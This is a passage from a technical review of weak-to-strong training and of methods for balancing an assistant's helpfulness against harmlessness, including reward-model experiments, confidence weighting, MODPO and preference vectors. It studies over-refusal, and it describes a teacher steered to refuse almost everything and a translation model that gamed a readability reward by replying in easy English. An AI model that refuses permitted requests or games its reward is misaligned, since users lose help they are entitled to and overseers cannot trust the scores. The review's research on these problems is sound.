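With a coupling of 1, the student discriminates better than either model did before training. The labeler has made it more cautious, but it still leans toward compliance because it leaned so far that way at the start. If this is right, measuring the student before training is as important as measuring the labeler.

The prediction about harmless requests is odd, though. A student that answered 90% of them is predicted to answer 94% after learning from a labeler that answered only 70%. In this model, any labeler that answers more than half of the harmless requests raises R, because the equations add its verdicts to the student's own as new evidence. That would be reasonable if the student and labeler made their errors independently, but models trained on similar text probably share many errors, so the sum counts the same evidence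 twice.

With a coupling of 1, the equations move a student that already has exactly the labeler's balance from 0.70 and 0.95 to 0.81 and 0.99. But if the student already gives each request the same probabilities as the labeler, ordinary training on soft labels would leave it unchanged. The equations also can't describe overfitting. As the coupling grows, the student's log odds approach the sum of its original log odds and the labeler's, whereas a student that fits the labels perfectly ends up with the labeler's log odds alone.

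Du and colleagues also built the model for the reverse case, where a large teacher trains a smaller student. They checked it against the refusal-token data, in which no model learns from another. Nobody has tested these predictions in a weak-to-strong experiment. The equations give some reason to expect that the student's own lean will partly survive, but their exact figures deserve little trust.

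### Confidence losses

Some methods deliberately give the student's own opinion more weight. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used trains the student toward a mixture of the labeler's probability and the student's own verdict:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,w(x) + \alpha\,\hat{s}(x)$$

Here $\hat{s}(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ grows over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. On language benchmarks, this made students copy fewer of the labeler's mistakes.

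The method could help or harm when applied to refusals. Suppose the labeler gives a refusal a probability of 0.80 for the household chemicals question, and the student gives it 0.30, which rounds to 0. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 0.20, so the student learns to answer, as it should. Now suppose the request is for the recipe, the labeler gives a refusal 0.95, and the student again gives it 0.30. The target is 0.24, so the student learns to answer that too. The method would reinforce the student's existing lean, whether toward compliance or too much caution.

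The original method has a partial safeguard, a rounding threshold set so that exactly half of each batch falls on either side. This suits benchmarks with equal numbers of each label. If the labels were "answer" and "refuse" and only 10% of requests were harmful, the rule would count half of the batch as refusals and push the student toward caution. Burns and colleagues advise estimating the proportion from the labeler's predictions when the classes are unequal, but a cautious labeler's predictions would reintroduce its bias toward refusing. With preference pairs, the two classes are normally "first reply better" and "second reply better", and keeping those equal does not limit how often refusals win.

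The method also fails on some ordinary tasks. Lang and colleagues found that, with GPT-2 as the labeler, the confidence loss raised accuracy on science questions from 77.9% to 82.2% but lowered it on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the labeler's own 64.9%. With a better labeler, it helped on BoolQ as well.

### Selective use of weak labels

Lang and colleagues propose using the student's own labels only where the student is likely to be right. They use gold labels from other datasets to train the student to estimate the probability that it knows an answer. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the student's answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise, the weak label stays, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. This method gave the best results on all three of their benchmarks, including 68.6% on BoolQ with the GPT-2 labeler.

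Those benchmarks have factual answers. For the helpfulness–harmlessness balance, knowing the answer would mean knowing the gold label for a borderline request, and a student can be confident in its prediction while still favoring helpfulness or harmlessness too much. The gold-labeled examples used to train the estimate would need to include both harmless requests that look dangerous and harmful ones that look innocent. Otherwise, the method would replace the labeler's judgments wherever the student's own tendencies are strongest.

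Other methods select by the labeler's confidence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, had small models label HH-RLHF pairs for larger ones. Training on only the 30% of pairs about which the labeler was most confident gave better results than training on all of them, and better than training on the human labels. Their full method keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by

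$$C = 2\,(p - 0.5)$$

where $p$ is the labeler's probability for the reply it prefers. Burns and colleagues had found that discarding unconfident labels helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. Preference labels may be close to that level, which could explain the difference. Afzali and colleagues judged success by whether a separate reward model preferred the trained model's replies to those of its starting model, so their results don't show what happened to R and S.

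Weighting by confidence can change the balance in the labels even when every verdict stays the same. Suppose a labeler prefers the refusal in 60 of 100 pairs, with a probability of 0.95 each time, and the answer in the other 40, with a probability of 0.70. The weights are 0.9 and 0.4, so refusals account for 77% of the total weight. Burns and colleagues selected the most confident examples separately within each class, and doing the same for refusals and answers would keep their proportions fixed.

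It would not remove refusals that are confident but wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026), which uses the labeler's internal representations to predict when its labels are reliable, cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the student's data differs from the labeler's training data. A small labeler trained mostly on blatant requests for harm would have this mismatch when labeling a question about storing bleach.

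## Experiments with one weak labeler

In the simplest experiments, one small model supplies the judgments and one larger model learns from them. Most of these experiments measure overall quality or test one goal at a time. None of the experiments below reports R and S for both the labeler and the student, so they give only indirect evidence about the balance.

### Gains on each goal

Le and colleagues give the fullest comparison of the two goals. They trained separate student reward models on three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. The helpfulness datasets are HelpSteer3, which has graded preferences from several annotators; UltraFeedback, which uses ratings from GPT-4; and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The harmlessness datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF; RAIL, which scores replies on several criteria for responsible AI; and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The Llama labeler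 has one billion parameters and the Qwen labeler 1.7 billion, and both students have eight billion.

With plain training on the weak labels, the models ranked these percentages of test pairs correctly:

| Dataset | Goal | Llama labeler | Llama student | Gain | Qwen labeler | Qwen student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Helpfulness | 74.03 | 75.74 | 1.71 | 75.74 | 72.68 | −3.06 |
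| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 69.47 | 72.60 | 3.13 | 71.05 | 71.50 | 0.45 |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 74.94 | 76.68 | 1.74 | 76.97 | 76.56 | −0.41 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 70.02 | 73.11 | 3.09 | 71.80 | 73.28 | 1.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 85.92 | 90.83 | 4.91 | 87.97 | 88.79 | 0.82 |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | 89.21 | 90.24 | 1.03 | 89.31 | 88.80 | −0.51 |

In both families, students gained more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. Llama students gained an average of 3.0 points on harmlessness and 2.2 on helpfulness, while Qwen students gained an average of 0.6 on harmlessness and lost 1.0 on helpfulness. Different students produced the harmlessness and helpfulness results, so this pattern is not evidence that any one student became more cautious. A reward model trained only on HelpSteer3 has no harmlessness score to weigh against its helpfulness score. To get a balance, a developer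 would have to combine two of these models and choose how to weight them.

Many of the Qwen gains are also too small to interpret. On four of the six datasets, the Qwen labeler was within one point of the ceiling, and the standard deviation between training runs was as high as 0.8 points. The Qwen student fell below its labeler on HelpSteer3 and RAIL, the two datasets with the most room for improvement.

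Reply length could contribute to the difference between the goals. The preferred reply is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in the helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% in the harmlessness datasets. A student that slightly favored short replies would therefore do better on harmlessness without being any better at recognizing harm. Le and colleagues did not test for this.

### Results on unfamiliar datasets

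Le and colleagues also tested each student, without further training, on the other two datasets for the same goal. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 ranked 54.4% of the HH-RLHF helpfulness pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Its labeler ranked 53.0% correctly.

Most of this failure would have occurred with gold labels too. A large Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels scored 61.0% on the HH-RLHF pairs, while one trained on HH-RLHF's gold labels scored 72.6%. The student fell about 18 points short of the second model, and the switch of dataset accounts for nearly 12 of those points. Across all 24 such tests, plain students fell short by 6.4 points on average, of which 5.2 came from the switch of dataset and about 1.2 from the weak labels.

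How well harmlessness transferred also depended on the training and test datasets. The Llama student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF judged 90.8% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 64.2% of the HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs. A student trained on RAIL did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than the student trained on that dataset, scoring 95.7%.

Even so, students did better than their labelers in 22 of the 24 tests. This time the larger gains were on helpfulness:

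| Average gain over the labeler | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 2.2 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar datasets | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

So the apparent tilt toward harmlessness depends on the choice of test pairs, which makes a general shift toward caution a less likely explanation.

Le and colleagues never tested a student trained on helpfulness data against harmlessness data, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues found below-chance scores in such cross-goal tests. If a weak labeler scored below chance but its strong student did not, that would suggest the student handles the conflict between the goals better.

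### Representation anchoring

Le and colleagues suspect that weak labels pull the student away from broadly useful features learned in pretraining and toward quirks of one dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, penalizes this movement in the student's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word).

1. Before training, make a frozen copy of the student.
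2. Run the student and the copy on the same two replies.
3. At the last layer, measure how far the student's hidden states have moved from the copy's, counting only tokens in the replies.
4. Add this distance, multiplied by a small weight, to the ordinary loss on the weak labels.

For a reply $y$ with $T$ tokens and hidden states of length $d$, the distance and the full loss are

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{copy}} \big\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\,\big[D(x,y_1) + D(x,y_2)\big]$$

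The best weight $\lambda$ was 0.0001. Anchoring made a typical training run about 14% longer, and developers can throw the copy away afterwards.

With anchoring, no student scored below its labeler on the dataset it was trained on. The Qwen student went from 3.06 points below its labeler to 0.33 above on HelpSteer3, and from slightly below to a tie on RAIL. On the HH-RLHF helpfulness pairs, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its labeler by 8.2 points, up from 1.5 with plain training. The average shortfall from weak labels fell from about 1.2 points to 0.2. But anchoring failed in at least one case, where the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 went from a tie with its labeler on the same HH-RLHF pairs to 2.6 points below.

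Simpler ways of restraining the student also helped. On HelpSteer3, the Llama student gained 1.71 points with plain training, 2.47 with early stopping, 2.69 with a penalty on changes to its weights, and 3.57 with anchoring. The weight penalty worked better than anchoring in tests on UltraFeedback. Making the anchor 100 times stronger reduced the gain to 2.58, so the student needs some freedom to change.

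To check what anchoring preserves, Le and colleagues froze the trained students and fitted a linear classifier to their hidden states. It predicted gold preferences on HelpSteer3 with 75.2% accuracy for the anchored student and 71.1% for the plain one. They caution that these accuracies reflect preferences as a whole and do not separate refusal from other attributes, such as wordiness.

Anchoring might lead the Llama student to keep more of its developer's balance and learn less of the labeler's, though nobody has tested this. The student started as an assistant that its developer had already trained to answer some requests and refuse others, and anchoring keeps its hidden states close to that starting point. Anchoring may not have this effect, because the final layer that turns hidden states into a score can still learn to favor refusals.

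### A harmlessness experiment with small models

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained reward models on harmlessness alone. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of Pythia, another family of open models, from 70 million parameters to one billion. The data came from CAI-Harmless, a set of single-turn preference pairs. They used 4,000 examples each for gold training, weak labeling and testing.

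Better labelers produced better students. But with more passes through the weak labels, students became less accurate and more like their labelers. GPT-2-XL, the largest student in its family, eventually fell below the 90.95% accuracy of its labeler, GPT-2-Base, the smallest model. The theory of inherited errors predicts this overfitting.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated reward model that is 80% sure about each pair in a set gets 80% of them right. Larger students tended to be less well calibrated. Longer training improved the students' calibration but made them less accurate. Both changes made them more like their labelers, which were small models that were less accurate but better calibrated.

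Calibration matters for the balance if a developer adds a harmlessness score to a helpfulness score. A harmlessness model that is too confident would produce exaggerated differences in score and could push the combined system toward refusal, even if it ranks every pair correctly. Yao and colleagues prove a limit on how much the calibration of student and labeler can differ:

$$\big|\text{MCE}(\text{student}) - \text{MCE}(\text{labeler})\big| \le 2\sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

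Here $d$ is the KL divergence between their predictions. MCE is marginal calibration error, which for a choice between two replies is twice the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The limit is loose because it allows the average gap to differ by 0.10 even when $d$ is 0.01, while the two smallest models had gaps of only 0.04 and 0.05.

The 70-million-parameter Pythia model reached 92.45% accuracy on this dataset with gold labels. Such a small model probably can't judge harm in any depth, so simple features may be enough to tell the two replies apart in most pairs. High accuracy on this dataset would then be weak evidence of accuracy on borderline requests. The experiment also did not measure helpfulness.

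### Unsafe prompts and toxic text

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) came closer to measuring discrimination, with a safety task in which a model had to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. The 6,421 unsafe prompts came from two public collections, and ChatGPT wrote most of the 5,047 safe ones. GPT-2 small was the labeler and GPT-2 medium was the student.

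The labeler was right 72.5% of the time, the student 75.0% and the ceiling model 86.3%, for a PGR of 0.18. Ye and colleagues give only overall accuracy, though, and a student could gain this much just by becoming more cautious. The following rates are invented, but they fit the reported accuracies closely if the test had the same mix of prompts as the full dataset:

| Model | Safe prompts accepted | Unsafe prompts flagged | Accuracy | K | Lean |
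|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labeler | 0.90 | 0.59 | 73% | 2.56 | −1.83 |
| Student | 0.87 | 0.66 | 75% | 2.56 | −1.24 |

This student flags prompts more readily than its labeler but is no better at telling safe ones from unsafe ones. Reporting the two rates separately would have shown whether the real student had become better at telling them apart or only flagged prompts more readily. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the labeler and student both accepted a safe prompt and missed an unsafe one, but a single example can't show how often the student copied such errors.

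The safe prompts are also a poor test of over-refusal, because the researchers asked ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts", which would mostly produce ordinary requests.

In the toxicity task, models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 families continued pieces of text, and an automated service rated the toxicity of the continuations. The average rating was 0.259 for the labeler, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. By the usual formula, the student recovered 63% of the gap. Ye and colleagues instead report 0.373, the share of the gap that remained. They did not check the quality of the continuations, so a student could have lowered its toxicity by writing blandly.

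### Feedback from a 125-million-parameter labeler

In the remaining experiments the student is an assistant that writes its own replies, and a separate judge scores what it writes.

*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, to label conversations from both parts of HH-RLHF. The labeler was first trained with DPO on human labels for some of the data. For each new pair of replies, it then preferred the one whose probability this training had raised more. The students, which had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the replies that the labeler preferred and then trained on its choices with DPO.

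The labeler agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time. Yet a 1.3-billion-parameter student trained on its labels averaged 4.84 on a separate reward model, compared with 4.63 for the same student trained on human labels and about 2.2 for the untrained model. Across five other random splits of the data, the student averaged 4.81 (variance 0.12) with the labeler's labels and 4.67 (variance 0.14) with human labels, which is a tie.

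Tao and Li then compared the labeler's disagreements with random ones:

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| All of the labeler's choices | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human labels with random flips | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only pairs where the labeler disagreed with humans | 0% | 4.01 |
| Flipped human labels alone, on randomly chosen pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

Random flips did much more damage than the labeler's own disagreements. This appears to contradict Burns and colleagues' experiment on science questions, in which students easily removed random errors but copied the labeler's own mistakes.

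The likely explanation is that many of these disagreements were not mistakes. When the labeler and the humans disagreed, the separate reward model agreed with the labeler 44.3% of the time. These pairs also tended to be close calls. When Tao and Li had GPT-4 judge each pair ten times, 66% of its verdicts matched its majority verdict on disputed pairs, compared with 84% on the others. A student loses little by copying the labeler's verdict on a near-tie. The science questions, however, had correct answers, so every disagreement there was an error.

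Tao and Li also checked whether the student was only copying its labeler. For each test prompt, they scored how closely a model's reply resembled the one humans had preferred, then correlated these scores between models. The student's scores correlated more strongly with those of a student trained on human labels ($R^2$ = 0.58) than with its labeler's ($R^2$ = 0.49). Tao and Li conclude that the student went beyond imitating its labeler. But the two students started from the same pretrained model, which could make their replies alike whatever labels they learned from.

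None of these measures separates helpfulness from harmlessness. The reward model gives one score, and GPT-4 compared students on 100 prompts under instructions to give a single rating covering helpfulness, harmlessness and level of detail. Students trained on weak and human labels won about equally often, but they could still have balanced the two goals quite differently. For example, one could have given better answers to ordinary questions while the other handled provocations better.

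### Confidence-weighted labels

Afzali and colleagues trained some students on each of the two parts of HH-RLHF separately and others on both together. Their labelers were OPT-125M and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Each learned from human labels on 30% of the data and labeled the rest. The score is how often the separate reward model preferred the trained student's replies to those of the model it started from, so 50% means no improvement.

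| Student | Training labels | Harmlessness data | Helpfulness data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion | Human | 66.2% | 66.4% | 64.4% |
| | Weak | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.9% |
| | Weak, weighted by confidence | 72.9% | 72.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Human | 65.1% | 54.4% | 61.8% |
| | Weak | 66.9% | 52.3% | 63.2% |
| | Weak, weighted by confidence | 72.0% | 70.8% | 75.2% |

With ordinary weak labels, the Qwen student improved far more on harmlessness than on helpfulness, where it barely changed. Human labels produced almost the same difference, so it probably did not come from the weak labeler. Weighting by confidence nearly removed the difference. The OPT student improved about equally on both goals with every kind of label.

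These figures are less precise than they look, since each comes from a single training run. In another comparison in the same paper, apparently with the same setup, students trained on human labels from both parts scored 71.5% for OPT and 71.1% for Qwen, which are seven and nine points higher, respectively, than in this table. With those scores, most of the advantage of weighted labels over human labels disappears, and for OPT human labels do better.

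The last column is the most relevant to the balance because it covers a single student that had to learn both goals. Afzali and colleagues tested this student on prompts from both parts of the dataset but report only a combined score. Separate scores for each goal would have shown whether weighting by confidence shifted the balance, as it can when the labeler is more confident about one kind of pair.

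Learning both goals together was harder for the labeler. OPT-125M agreed with human labels on 69.1% of harmlessness pairs and 64.2% of helpfulness pairs when it trained on each part separately, but on only 63.8% of pairs when it trained on both. The two parts are almost the same size, so we would expect about 67% agreement if combining them had not reduced accuracy.

A higher score can reflect greater willingness to answer. Before preference training, one student said it didn't have the information when asked how to keep a baby's teeth clean. After training, it suggested a damp cloth or a soft toothbrush, and the reward model's score rose from −19.5 to 7.0. The student became more helpful on this prompt, but the example cannot show whether it also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

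### Weak-to-strong preference optimization

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, replaced the labeler's verdicts with a record of how preference training had changed the labeler itself. By the relation behind DPO, such a change implies a reward, which Zhu and colleagues read from a small model and apply to a large one. The ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{weak, after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{weak, before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

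Training approximates this by minimizing, for each reply in a dataset, the squared difference between $\gamma$ times the student's change in log probability and the small model's change, divided by the reply's length. The small model never compares two replies, so its balance as an assistant matters here rather than as a judge.

The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the student follows the change in the small model. At $\gamma = 1$, the student's probabilities should change by the same factor as the small model's. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the value in the main experiments, that factor is raised to the tenth power.

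Suppose a model can only refuse or answer the household chemicals question. Preference training raised the small model's chance of refusing from 20% to 33%, which doubles the odds of refusal. The large model starts with a 10% chance of refusing. By the formula, this rises to 18% when $\gamma$ is 1, 31% when it is 0.5, and 99% when it is 0.1.

If all requests of the same kind are alike, the formula divides every change in logit(R) and logit(S) by $\gamma$, and so every change in K and lean too. A low $\gamma$ would magnify an improvement in the small model's discrimination and a shift in its lean by the same factor.

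Zhu and colleagues do report amplification. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, preference training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring that change raised a seven-billion-parameter model from 39.7% to 49.6%. They leave the reason open, but their own control experiment points to $\gamma$. When they took the change from a seven-billion-parameter model and applied it to that model's own starting point, so that nothing was weak, the results were:

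| Model | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.7% |
| After DPO | 11.2% |
| Transfer with $\gamma$ = 1 | 10.9% |
| Transfer with $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 14.9% |
| Transfer with $\gamma$ = 0.1 | 15.3% |

At $\gamma$ = 1, the transfer reproduced DPO almost exactly. Lowering $\gamma$ amplified DPO's effect without any weaker model. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 added very little, so real training doesn't produce changes as extreme as those in the two-reply example.

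Arena-Hard measures helpfulness. Zhu and colleagues also ran a test on HH-RLHF, which involves both helpfulness and harmlessness, with the same two sizes of Qwen model and a $\gamma$ of 0.1. GPT-4o mini compared the large model's replies with the replies humans had preferred. The large model won 38.8% of comparisons after learning only to imitate preferred replies, 57.8% after ordinary DPO, and 61.8% after the transfer from the small model. A second judge ranked the three versions in the same order.

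The judge's instructions mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. The judge had to say which response "both minimizes harm and responds appropriately", then explain which one better avoids harmful material, and finally pick the more helpful one. A student could therefore win more often by refusing more, by giving better answers, or both. Zhu and colleagues say they did not consider safety when designing the method, and they did not measure refusals. It is therefore unknown whether the method amplifies lean in practice, though the formula gives a clear reason to check.

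### A teacher that refuses almost everything

The teacher in *SafeSteer*, by contrast, is no weaker than the student. It is a copy of the student's base model that the researchers steered toward refusal. An assistant that copied this teacher's overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness would be useless, but the students did not pick up its habit of refusing harmless instructions.

The student avoided the teacher's over-refusal because training covered only harmful prompts and only 50 tokens of text. Refusing is usually right on those prompts, so the student learned from the teacher where it was reliable, and the training data contained no examples of it refusing harmless requests.

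This suggests that a student's balance depends on both the labeler's own balance and which requests it judges. A very cautious labeler might do little damage if it judges only clearly harmful requests. But someone has to sort the requests first, and borderline ones, such as the household chemicals question, are the hardest to sort. The result was also easy to see because the teacher was extreme. A weak labeler that refuses 20% of harmless requests would cause subtler changes, and *SafeSteer* does not show how an ordinary student would respond to them.

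### What each experiment can establish

The studies provide different kinds of evidence about the three possible outcomes:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Copying | Shifting | Improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Each goal, in separate students | Most students beat their labelers, so they did not copy every error | Gains differ by goal, but the order reverses on unfamiliar datasets | Better ranking within each goal |
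| Yao and colleagues | Harmlessness only | Longer training moved students toward their labelers | No evidence | Better labelers gave better students, but long training could erase the gain |
| Ye and colleagues | Accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts; toxicity | One example of a shared error | Could explain the gain in accuracy | Could also explain it |
| Tao and Li | Both goals in one student, with one score | Replies tracked the human-trained student's more closely than the labeler's | No evidence | Overall quality matched training on human labels |
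| Afzali and colleagues | Each goal in separate students; both in one student, with one score | No direct evidence | Qwen gains differed by goal, but human labels had the same effect | Higher overall quality with confidence weighting |
| Zhu and colleagues | Both goals in one student, with one verdict | Expected at $\gamma$ = 1 | The formula predicts amplification at lower settings, but nobody has measured it | Higher overall quality |
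| *SafeSteer* | Refusal of harmless requests | The student did not copy the teacher's over-refusal | No evidence about weak labelers | No evidence about weak labelers |

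## Separate labelers for helpfulness and harmlessness

A developer can also use one labeler to compare replies only by helpfulness and another to compare them only by harmlessness, then combine the two sets of judgments.

This removes the hidden criterion. When a single labeler switched criteria without recording them, its comparisons could not show that a safe partial answer was almost as safe as a refusal. A labeler that judges only harmlessness can show it. If it scores the refusal, the partial answer and full compliance at 10, 9 and 0, it picks the refusal over the partial answer 73% of the time and over full compliance practically always, which reveals one small gap and one large one. (The labeler has to waver a little for this to work. If it picked the safer reply every time, its choices would reveal only the order.)

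The developer can also test each labeler against gold labels for that labeler's goal, and replace one without changing the other. Because the developer applies the weights after labeling, changing the balance requires no new labels.

With separate labelers, however, the two scores need a common scale. The size of a harmlessness gap reflects how consistently the labeler picks the safer reply, so a developer can't tell from it how much helpfulness the extra safety is worth. *MetaAligner* (2024) notes that reward-model scores for the goals in HH-RLHF have no unified range.

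The labelers' errors can also compound or cancel when their scores are averaged. Suppose the harmlessness labeler undervalues an informative answer about storing bleach by one point. If the helpfulness labeler also undervalues it by a point, the average is one point too low, but if the helpfulness labeler overvalues it by a point, the errors cancel. Testing each labeler alone would show errors of the same size in both cases, so the developer has to test the combination as well.

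In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early example of this division of labor, people supplied the helpfulness comparisons, and a language model supplied the harmlessness comparisons by judging pairs of replies against short written principles. Anthropic then trained one preference model on both sets. The researchers knew which criterion each label reflected, but the final score still combined the two goals, weighted in effect by the proportions of the data. The project also did not test weak supervision, since the model that judged harmlessness was large.

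### Weighted sums and the spread of scores

The standard way to keep the goals apart for longer is to train two reward models and add their scores:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)$$

The assistant then trains on $r$ with the usual KL penalty. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this multi-objective RLHF. Training one assistant for each of several values of $\lambda$ gives a range of balances to choose from.

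The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance only if both scores have a similar spread. The table gives invented scores for three replies to the request for a gas recipe. In the last two columns, the harmlessness labeler ranks the replies in the same order as before, but its scores are twice as far apart. Both averages use equal weights.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Harmlessness, double spread | Average |
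|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Safety advice | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 7 | 5 |
| Recipe | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

The safety advice ranks first with equal spreads, but the double spread moves the flat refusal ahead of it, although nobody decided that harm should count for more. The nominal weights are one half each, but harmlessness effectively has two thirds of the weight. Setting $\lambda$ to 2/3 would restore the original ranking.

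Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out the effect on training. They study GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For an unweighted sum of two rewards, they prove that the correlation between reward $i$ and the final training signal is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + C}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

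where $\sigma_i$ is that reward's standard deviation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum, and $C$ is the covariance of the two rewards. Take a standard deviation of 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. If the scores are unrelated, the correlations are 0.45 and 0.89. On harmful requests, though, the goals often conflict. If the two scores have a correlation of −0.5, helpfulness has a correlation of exactly 0 with the training signal and harmlessness has one of 0.87. The student would feel no pressure toward helpfulness at all, under weights that look equal.

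Their remedy is to standardize each reward within the group of sampled replies before adding:

$$A = \sum_i \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{sd}(r_i)}$$

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned easy English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. With standardized rewards, the two scores were 0.69 and 0.66. A judge preferred this model's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

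*GDPO* (2026) reports that when one goal is much easier than the others, a model often pursues that goal regardless of the weights, and that making rewards conditional worked better than raising the weight on the most important goal. Harmlessness could be the easier goal here, since a model can score well on it by flatly refusing.

Standardizing scores within each prompt can amplify noise. On a question about a tax form, every sampled reply may be equally safe, so the harmlessness scores differ only by noise. Dividing by their small spread gives that noise as much influence as real differences in helpfulness. Standardizing across the whole dataset would avoid this. Another measure of spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, appears in *SAW* (2026), but it doesn't suit Bradley–Terry scores because their mean is arbitrary.

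### Multi-objective DPO

Zhou and colleagues reach the same target without reinforcement learning. Their method, multi-objective DPO or MODPO, first fits a reward model to the harmlessness labels and then trains the assistant on the helpfulness pairs with an adjusted DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\big[\Delta_\pi - (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_{\text{safe}}\big]\right)\right]$$

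Here $\Delta_\pi$ is the quantity inside ordinary DPO, namely $\beta$ times the assistant's change in log odds between the preferred and the rejected reply. $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ is the harmlessness score of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. When the more helpful reply is the more harmful one, $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ is negative, which makes the loss smaller from the start and trains the assistant less strongly toward that reply.

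With unlimited data, $\Delta_\pi$ equals the weighted sum of the two score gaps, so MODPO has the same scale problem in full. In the table above, the safety advice scores 2 points higher than the refusal on helpfulness and 1.5 points lower on harmlessness. Equal weights give $\Delta_\pi$ = 0.25, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the odds of advice against refusal rise by a factor of about 12. If the harmlessness scores have twice the spread, $\Delta_\pi$ is −0.5 and the same odds fall by a factor of about 150.

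Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. In a simulation where two existing reward models supplied the labels, MODPO's range of balances was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO was usually better on helpfulness and multi-objective RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is easy to discover. MODPO also did better than adding two DPO losses. Training one assistant took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with multi-objective RLHF.

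A later comparison suggests that the nominal weights are a poor guide to the resulting balance. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran MODPO with equal weights on two models. They measured harmlessness as the share of safe replies to AdvBench's harmful requests, and helpfulness as a win rate on ordinary instructions.

| Model | Safe replies before | Safe replies after MODPO | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after MODPO |
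|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 46.7% | 48.5% | 50.0% | 68.0% |
| Mistral | 20.2% | 66.2% | 26.8% | 70.3% |

The Llama model improved almost entirely in helpfulness, while the Mistral model improved about equally in helpfulness and harmlessness. The models had different starting points, so score scales may not fully explain this difference.

### Preference vectors

Other methods combine the goals inside the model's parameters. Liang and colleagues, whose preference vectors came up earlier only for their refusal rates, train four copies of one model with DPO. Two learn from the helpfulness labels, one with the labels as they are and one with every label reversed, and two do the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the parameters of each reversed copy from those of its partner gives a vector $\phi$ for that goal, and the final model is

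$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{safe}}\,\phi_{\text{safe}}$$

The coefficients $\eta$ set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer can change them in seconds, without training. Liang and colleagues found that both goals change smoothly with the coefficients, and used 1 for each by default.

On the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, building the vectors from both the ordinary and reversed copies, rather than the ordinary copies alone, raised the helpfulness score from 1.45 to 2.00 and the harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25. The next table compares these full vectors with two methods based on reinforcement learning. One of them, Reward Soup, averages the parameters of models trained separately for each goal.

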